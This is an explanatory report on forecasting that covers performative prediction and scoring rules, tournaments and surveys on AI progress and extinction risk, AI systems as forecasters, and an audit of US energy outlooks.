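The 1954 proofs required a response without jumps, but real responses often have them. For example, counsellors may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff, so a tiny change in the forecast can make a large difference to the student. Forecasters also seldom know R. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the computer scientist Juan Carlos Perdomo showed that they can find calibrated forecasts anyway.

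1. **The distribution map.** For every forecasting rule, the distribution map gives the pattern of outcomes that would follow if someone used that rule. In a medical example, x stands for facts about a patient, such as age and smoking history, p for the forecast of heart disease, and y for what happens, with 1 for disease and 0 for none. The forecast can affect y through treatment or a change of diet, but it can't change the facts in x. The forecaster doesn't know the map, and learns about it only by using a rule and watching the results.

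2. **Performative calibration.** The forecasts have to match the outcomes after people have reacted. Perdomo requires

   |E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

   for every c in a chosen set of tests. The error is y − p, and ε is a small tolerance. Each test gives more weight to certain cases, for example smokers with a forecast of about 30%. If the only test gives every case the same weight, the average forecast has to match the average outcome, and nothing more.

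3. **A game against an opponent.** The forecaster now plays many rounds against an opponent who sees each forecast and then picks the outcome. Even here, known algorithms keep the average error small. One of them, in simplified form, keeps a running total of past errors for cases like the present one, giving more weight to forecasts close to the one under consideration. It then looks for a forecast at which this total is zero. If the total is positive all the way up to 100%, past outcomes have been too high for the forecasts, so the algorithm publishes 100%, which no outcome can exceed. If the total is negative all the way down to 0%, it publishes 0%. In each case, the new error can't reinforce the old ones, whatever the opponent does.

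4. **Back to real people.** The opponent could choose any outcome at all, so a method that works against the opponent also works when people react to forecasts in some fixed but unknown way. After n rounds, the forecaster picks at random one of the rules used along the way and applies it to the next case. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many observations reduce it about tenfold.

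The proof allows people's responses to jump after a small change in the forecast, but the forecaster needs many rounds in which the same forecast would lead to the same distribution of outcomes. A government can get those rounds when it forecasts heart disease or school graduation, but not when an event will happen only once or when people change how they react as they learn more about the forecasts.

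Perdomo also proved that these forecasts may be a poor choice. For yes-or-no outcomes, he showed that calibration with a suitable set of tests makes a rule "performatively stable", meaning that no rival rule in the comparison would have made smaller squared errors on the outcomes that followed the published forecasts. However, publishing a rival rule's forecasts might have led to different outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable rule to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it.

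In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the published forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point lower if it is above 50%. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a tiny bit more can be as close to calibrated as anyone wants. The average squared error is then 0.25, and no other forecast does worse. Publishing 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, with an average squared error of 0.01. Publishing 100% would give the same error, but the event would happen 99% of the time. If the event is a bank failure, a government cares which of these two equally accurate forecasts the forecaster publishes.

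### How accuracy scores can punish a useful warning

Forecasting tournaments and agencies often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the published chance is p and the chance after people react is q, the expected score is

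q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

For the harm with q = 0.8 − 0.6p, this gives:

| Published chance | Chance of harm after people react | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 32% | 0.45 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.80 |

The warning of 80% cuts the rate of harm to 32%, but its Brier score is much worse than that of the 50% forecast, which is calibrated and leaves the rate at 50%. No forecast in this example scores better than 50%, so an agency that paid its forecasters by Brier score would reward them for publishing it, even though 18 more harms would occur in every 100 cases than if they had all published 80%. Forecasts of 100% and 0% both score 0.80, although the harm is four times as common after a forecast of 0%.

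The bank example has the same defect. Published forecasts of a 5% and a 95% chance of a bank run both have an expected score of 0.0475, but the second produces 19 times as many runs.

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) gives the example of the many American school districts that predict which students may not graduate so that they can help them early. If the help works, more of those students graduate and the predictions look wrong. The paper treats accuracy and good results as separate objectives. If y is 1 for a student who graduates and ŷ is the prediction, the first objective is to minimise (ŷ − y)² and the second is to minimise 1 − y, which does not include the prediction. Kim and Perdomo propose a single model that estimates the chance of graduation under each possible decision, which officials can then use for either objective. However, they assume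 that the training data come from students for whom the decision was made at random.

Agencies still should not exaggerate. People who keep hearing 80% and see harm in a third of cases may stop taking precautions. A more honest option is a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of an outcome if some event or policy occurs. Here the agency could publish an 80% chance of harm without precautions and a 20% chance with full precautions. People would then know both the danger and how much precautions would reduce it. But only one of these situations can occur in each case, so the agency cannot check both parts of the forecast.

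### Moore's law as a roadmap

In the computer chip industry, a forecast that changed behaviour was useful to the people who acted on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. He later changed the period to two years. Companies began to plan around this observation, which became known as Moore's law. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) quotes Moore's view that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep to the predicted pace.

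The American Semiconductor Industry Association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps in the 1990s. This helped companies, investors and governments coordinate research and investment. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software, often from different companies. A supplier has little reason to finish its part years before the others, so a shared date is valuable even if nobody is sure that the industry can meet it.

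Moore's law could help bring about the progress it predicted because the firms that believed it had the engineers and money to make it come true, and competition to keep pace with it gave them a reason to try. A ministry that publishes a target for a technology in which firms see no profit may get no such response. It is also hard to say how much Moore's law sped up the industry, because there was no chip industry without the forecast to compare against, and strong demand for faster computers would have pushed firms to improve their chips anyway.

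Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can affect how it develops. They define AGI mainly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Optimistic forecasts may speed up development by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Shared timelines could also help people coordinate safety research and prepare regulations. But forecasters and AI companies belong to overlapping social networks, so they may all make the same mistake and then act on it together.

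### How large are these effects?

Real reactions may be much weaker than those in the examples above, which are strong to make the problem easy to see. Simon worried about voters who respond to polls by joining the leader (a bandwagon effect) or rallying to the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Skalaban studied the 1980 American presidential election and found that favourable polls had helped Ronald Reagan, but that the bandwagon effect was modest and was strongest among voters with the weakest political opinions. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, report that researchers disagree on the strength of both effects. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* points out that it isn't clear which effect is more common, and the answer may depend on the country and the kind of election.

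Financial models have sometimes changed the markets they describe. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied the Black-Scholes-Merton model for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Traders used the model to decide what to buy and sell, which moved prices closer to its predictions. MacKenzie distinguished between models that people merely use, models that change people's behaviour, and models that make the world more like themselves. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) claims that every machine-learning system in use at least changes behaviour. That seems too sweeping, since a forecast may have no effect if nobody acts on it or the forecaster has no economic power.

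The effect of a forecast is hard to measure because people who receive different forecasts usually also differ in ways that affect the outcome. A bank charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, and the higher payments may push some of them into default, but they might have defaulted anyway. If the bank's model always gives the same prediction for the same kind of borrower, its records contain no similar borrowers with a different prediction for comparison. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that, in general, such records are not enough to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the borrower's existing risk.

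Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify situations in which researchers can measure a prediction's effect on the outcome. Some models include an element of chance, so similar people receive different predictions. Others sort people into a few categories, so a researcher can compare people just above and just below a boundary. In both cases the organisation has to record its predictions, the facts about each person and the outcome. The researchers also calculate the additional error when an organisation ignores the effect and replaces one model with another. In their simplest case, this error grows with the square of the effect's strength, so doubling the strength quadruples the error.

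Recent research on performative prediction is mostly theoretical and gives governments little help in estimating the effects of their own forecasts. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) proves limits on how badly a model can perform on new data when people's reactions have changed its training data, the population it is meant for, or both. Kehrenberg and colleagues classify methods by how much a forecaster knows about the distribution map, which describes how predictions change the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes performative effects as common whenever a prediction concerns people, and discusses ways to counteract or exploit them. These results are useful to someone who already knows how people react. An agency that doesn't know could randomly vary the wording or timing of its warnings across towns and compare what people do, provided this leaves no one in danger.

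## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

For about forty years, psychologists have asked people to put probabilities on future events and then checked the results. They have learned a lot about how well people forecast events up to a year ahead, and much less about forecasts of five years or more. They know least about how well people forecast what would happen if the government adopted a particular rule, which is what regulators usually ask.

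### How a tournament works

The organiser of a forecasting tournament writes questions that will have a clear answer by a set date, such as whether a country will hold a presidential election before 1 March. The organiser also states in advance what evidence will settle each question. Forecasters give probabilities and can usually revise them as news comes in. After the set date, the organiser scores each forecaster.

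Under the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, honesty pays as long as the forecast doesn't change the event. Suppose a forecaster believes that something has a 70% chance of happening but reports r. The expected score is

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r²

This is lowest at r = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% would raise it to 0.30. Some organisers prefer a logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The penalty is 0.69 for someone who gave 50% and 4.6 for someone who gave 1%. For someone who called the event impossible, it is infinite, and no later forecasts can offset it.

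Scores depend on how hard the questions are. Anyone can score well by giving a 1% chance to unlikely events that then don't happen, so organisers compare forecasters who answered the same questions, or compare them with a simple rule such as "nothing will change". Organisers also combine forecasts, often by taking the median, because individual errors partly cancel out.

### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

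*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock came to test expert forecasts after noticing in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going. From the mid-1980s until 2003 he collected more than 82,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who made a living from political or economic commentary and advice. A typical question was whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. On average the experts were about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts, the comparison that made Tetlock's 2005 book famous. Simple statistical rules that extended recent trends did better than the experts. Among the experts, those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything by one big theory.

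Tetlock looked for people who could do better. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which research teams forecast the answers to about 500 questions about world events. Most questions were resolved between a month and a year after they were asked. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues entered as the Good Judgment Project, with about 2,800 volunteers in the first year. In their book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

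After each year, the researchers named the top 2% of volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together. About 70% of them stayed in the top 2% the following year, so luck can't explain most of their success. A 2015 study by Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Those eight extra months could help an official prepare for a border closure or an oil shortage.

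A regulator drafting rules for a new technology needs long-term forecasts. In Tetlock's study of experts, accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, and few researchers have tested longer forecasts because the results take so long to arrive. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published one of the few such tests, which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post on automated forecasting, calls this work the "lone bright spot" in research on long-term forecasts. However, the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. Most countries without nuclear weapons in 1997 still have none, and few technologies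 are that stable.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tournaments are especially hard to use for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or something comparably permanent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that near-term proxies for the distant events are hard to find.

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, tried to get round these problems with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how the organisers brought together superforecasters and specialists in the relevant risks from June to October 2022. The 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and earned money for accuracy and for persuading one another. Nobody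 could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, so for the distant risks the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, relies on the assumption that the best way to predict other careful people's answers is to try hard to find the truth.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI in fact achieved:

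| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave these four results an average chance of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were too cautious about these results but too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

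The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Their scores and those of the tournament's other participants were within 0.18 standard deviations of one another, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

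The four AI results are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be, because they all came from the same improvement in language models. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute disagree about how to interpret them. Some told Astral Codex Ten that even good forecasters get some questions wrong and may have made one big correlated error. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method, starting from the historical frequency of similar events and adjusting it slightly, works badly for AI.

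Many people had hoped the results would show whose views on the long-term danger to trust. In 2022 the median AI expert in the tournament had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster had put it at 0.38%. The researchers divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't justify dismissing either the optimists or the pessimists as bad forecasters. The analysis could have missed a weak relationship, because it relied on only 38 questions across many subjects and the participants differed little in skill.

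Debate during the tournament changed few participants' minds. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most, but much of their disagreement came from different views of how the world works.

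More XPT questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

### A monthly panel on AI

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same group for new forecasts about once a month. The group includes more than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The repeated forecasts let researchers see how the panellists' views change and find the first errors without waiting decades.

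Some forecasting errors appeared almost immediately. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The score reached the 2030 forecast about five years early, though a reader pointed out that it meant five problems out of fifteen, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds.

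In the spring of 2026 the panel made a similar mistake about the length of programming task that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. These misses were in the same direction as those of 2022, which makes it harder to attribute them all to bad luck.

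The same survey also covered AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if they did, expected them to agree in 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability but expected agreement in 2047.

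In the two latest waves for which results are available, from May to July 2026, panellists had to imagine different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the dangers, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the benefits. The median experts answered as follows:

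| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

They expected people's satisfaction with their lives to stay about the same in either case.

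Small details of wording can decide whether an event counts towards a forecast. In the wave on risks, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models had already been released. A minister who saw only the 50% might think that no government had yet restricted access to an AI system in this way.

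The institute itself once misdescribed a forecast. In its first report, the institute said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. An expert certain that 23% of the panel would pick "rapid" and 49% "moderate" would have answered 23%, while seeing no chance that "rapid" would come first. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Readers noticed the problem in November 2025, and the institute corrected the report.

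### What AI researchers say depends on the question

Surveys cost less to run than tournaments, and in most of them the answers are never scored for accuracy. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran one of the largest, with 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others about full automation of labour, which it defined as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

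The researchers' forecast date for machines being better at every occupation was 69 years later than their date for machines being better at every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The researchers did not have to allow for slow employers or hostile unions, since they were told in both questions to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. Perhaps it is easier to imagine a machine doing "every task" than replacing a particular surgeon. Whatever the reason, a government that planned around either date would be relying on how a question was phrased.

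Questions about extinction had a similar problem. The median researcher gave a 5% probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10% when the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but the difference shows how unstable such numbers are. The people who choose to answer may also differ from those who don't.

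### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any of these extinction estimates. They accept that forecasting can be useful in general, but object that a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom, and that nobody can justify a particular probability of extinction from AI.

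Insurers can justify the price of a policy by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. AI has never caused an extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Physicists can estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of observed small ones and a physical model, but there is no comparable model of technological progress and government. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In the XPT, a quarter of AI experts put the extinction risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on the chart.

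A good track record doesn't help much here, they argue, because exaggerating tiny risks hardly worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who knows the exact chance of every event and another who knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. To have a 95% chance of the scores showing that the first is better, one would need about 100 million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

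This example overstates the problem because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough. Far fewer would be needed to detect the exaggeration if all the questions were about rare events. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, about five should happen, and the chance of none happening would be less than 1%. But nobody can collect 500 events that resemble human extinction caused by AI, so the objection still holds for this risk.

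Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score encourages unsure forecasters to pick a higher number, because a probability that is far too low can badly damage their overall score. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters' lower numbers more than the experts', because trained forecasters did better than specialists in earlier research. The later XPT results weaken that argument, since the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI.

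Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, replied that governments can't avoid probabilities. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, and people understand such words very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. They rightly point out that people also misunderstand numbers. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

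Hickman's best example is the forecasting of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence for using probabilities in a crisis, when news arrives daily and the outcome is known within weeks. People forecasting extinction by 2100 have far less evidence to update on and may never learn who was right.

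The two sides disagree less in practice than it sounds. Hickman thinks such forecasts help officials mainly by identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe, and that the exact spread of estimates matters less. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, as long as the outcome is clear. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked whether such policies shouldn't also work if the risk is high. That condition seems fair, but meeting it might require more than Narayanan and Kapoor would like.

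Another reader pointed out that even a perfectly accurate probability of doom would leave it unclear how much another precaution would help. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody tried to deflect it, and then estimate how much a deflection would reduce that risk. AI has no similar baseline. Companies already work on making their products controllable, so it isn't clear which precautions an estimate assumes.

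### Forecasts that suppose a policy

A conditional forecast seems to solve this problem, because the person asking for it states which event or policy to assume. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of whether AI would help people cause epidemics. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a team of top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4% on the assumption that AI had that ability but strong safeguards were also in place, including compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genes and protections against misuse of AI models.

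Such numbers are much more useful to a health ministry than a single probability of disaster, because they help it judge both how worried to be and what to do. Most of the experts also expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time of publication.

However, the chance of harm given a safeguard is not always the chance of harm if the government introduces one. Governments often adopt strict rules because they have seen signs of danger. Suppose there are two equally likely situations, one dangerous and one fairly safe, and a rule that halves the risk in both:

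| | Dangerous | Fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts the rule | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of harm without the rule | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of harm with the rule | 10% | 1% |

A forecaster who knows all this but not which situation applies would calculate

P(harm | rule) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 9%

The same calculation gives a risk of 5.3% when the government doesn't adopt the rule. Both forecasts are correct, but together they make the rule look harmful, because a government's decision to adopt it is evidence of danger. The risk would be 5.5% if the government always imposed the rule and 11% if it never did. This is again the difference between prediction and intervention, and more accurate forecasters would still produce the misleading figures, only with more precision.

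Some survey respondents may avoid this mistake by imagining that a government simply introduces the safeguard tomorrow. Others may imagine a world in 2030 that already has it, and assume that there must have been a scare. Unless the question specifies which scenario to imagine, the median can mix answers to both.

The median expert in LEAP puts the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% in the rapid-progress scenario and 2% in the slow-progress scenario, but a treaty that slowed AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Progress might be slow because of technical obstacles or because governments have agreed to be careful, and the dangers could be quite different in the two cases.

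One remedy is to ask forecasters about the dangerous and the fairly safe situations separately. Within each column of the table, the comparison correctly shows that the rule halves the risk. This works only if the forecasters can identify whatever drives both the rule's adoption and the harm. The number of cases also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far more than any panel would work through.

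### AI as a forecaster

An AI system would not get bored with 1,024 combinations, and AI has recently become good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with people on a changing set of questions. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still found superforecasters modestly ahead. By July 2026 the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. When Harford looked at the ForecastBench table that autumn, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

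Researchers and forecasting companies still dispute how close AI has come to the best human forecasters. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with answers that superforecasters gave in 2024. On questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, ForecastBench also supplies the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of 527 forecasters had clearly beaten that price by August 2026, and that 442 had done worse. The median superforecaster was one of the two that came closest, so parity between AI and superforecasters on these questions may partly mean that both stayed near the market price.

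*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI systems with people who were competing at the time. Ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is well within the range of chance. The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened, so a 0.26-point lead is roughly the difference between saying 50.13% and 50%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, or roughly 61% against 50%. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

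Governments may therefore soon be able to buy good short-term forecasts on any subject cheaply from AI systems. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. But according to Astral Codex Ten, in tests about a year earlier by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions.

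Claims about cause and effect are even harder to test, because nobody can rerun a year with a different law. Researchers at the institute are trying to avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to measure the decision's effects. An AI system that can predict those effects might also be better at predicting the effects of real policies, but the skill might not transfer, because the game's rules never change.

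AI forecasters also make some of the mistakes about AI that human forecasters make. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among their failures. The institute's researchers say that telling the system to assume fast AI progress, an obvious fix, makes it raise all its estimates about AI without working out what such progress would imply.

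Long-range forecasts by AI systems are hard to test before the outcome is known. Developers can test improvements to a system without waiting for new events by giving it only the news available up to some past date and asking it to forecast what came next. This test is convincing only if the system's training data didn't include the outcome, and data from today's internet includes the outcomes of the last 25 years. A fair test of the system's forecasts for 2050 therefore has to wait until that year.

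## How official forecasts of technology and the economy turned out

Government agencies have been forecasting energy use, inflation and construction costs for decades, so many of their forecasts, unlike those for 2050, can already be checked against what happened. Utilities, ministries and central banks acted on these forecasts, which rarely happens with tournament forecasts.

### How an audit works

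An auditor collects all the forecasts an agency published on a subject, so that famous failures aren't overrepresented, and compares them with what happened. The auditor then groups the errors by how far ahead the agency was forecasting, since an agency that is 2% off after one year may be 20% off after ten. The direction of the errors also matters. If an agency's forecasts are too high nine times out of ten, it probably has a bias, unless a single surprise affected them all.

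An average error of 8% means little by itself, so auditors, like tournament organisers, compare the agency with a simple rule such as "no change" or "same trend". A common measure is

skill = 1 − (agency's average error / simple rule's average error)

Suppose a country uses 100 units of electricity, an agency forecasts that it will use 110 in five years, and it ends up using 102. The agency's forecast was off by 8 units, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 2, so the agency's skill is 1 − 8/2 = −3. A perfect forecast would score 1, and one as accurate as the no-change forecast would score 0.

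An audit like this can't show whether a forecast improved a decision, because nobody knows what officials would have done without it. A utility that overestimated demand by 10% may have lost nothing if it would have built the same power station anyway, while one that underestimated demand by 3% may have caused a blackout. A forecast may also look bad because people heeded its warning.

An official forecast can be wrong because the model is inaccurate, because the agency assumed that policy would stay the same, or because somebody wanted a particular number. Better data can improve a model, but they won't help much if the people who supply the number benefit when it is wrong.

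### American energy outlooks

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a statistical agency, projects American energy use, production and prices decades ahead. Its main projection, the Reference case, assumes that current laws stay in force and temporary ones expire on schedule. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares Reference cases published since 1994 with what happened up to 2021. Its figures for individual sources of electricity start with the 2007 outlook.

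| Quantity | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear electricity | 3.9% | 63% |
| Total electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% |
| Gas-fired electricity | 19.8% | 8% |
| Wind electricity | 29.4% | 16% |
| Price of imported crude oil, after inflation | 45.6% | 33% |
| Solar electricity | 46.2% | 20% |
| Coal-fired electricity | 48.8% | 98% |

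EIA's forecasts were most accurate for things that change slowly. People keep their cars and boilers for years, and nuclear plants run steadily for decades, whereas prices can double in months. Some of the percentage errors are also misleading. The average error for net petroleum imports was 487.5%, largely because imports shrank to almost nothing, which made even small misses large in percentage terms. But EIA did get the direction wrong, since its outlooks from 1998 to 2018 showed the United States as a net importer of petroleum through 2020, and the country became a net exporter in late 2019.

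Forecasts over shorter periods are usually more accurate, but a shock can still make them wrong. The 2016 outlook was within 0.1% of actual energy use in 2019 but 8.2% too high for 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. According to EIA's table, even the 2020 outlook was 7.1% too high for 2020.

EIA's audit does not compare its forecasts with a simple rule. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) did so in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, using 18 quantities and the outlooks from 2003 to 2014. A forecast of no change did better than EIA's Reference case on 10 of the 18, though they note that the period suited this rule because some long trends had stalled. A straight line through recent data did significantly better than EIA on eight quantities, but only when they chose the number of past years with hindsight that no forecaster has.

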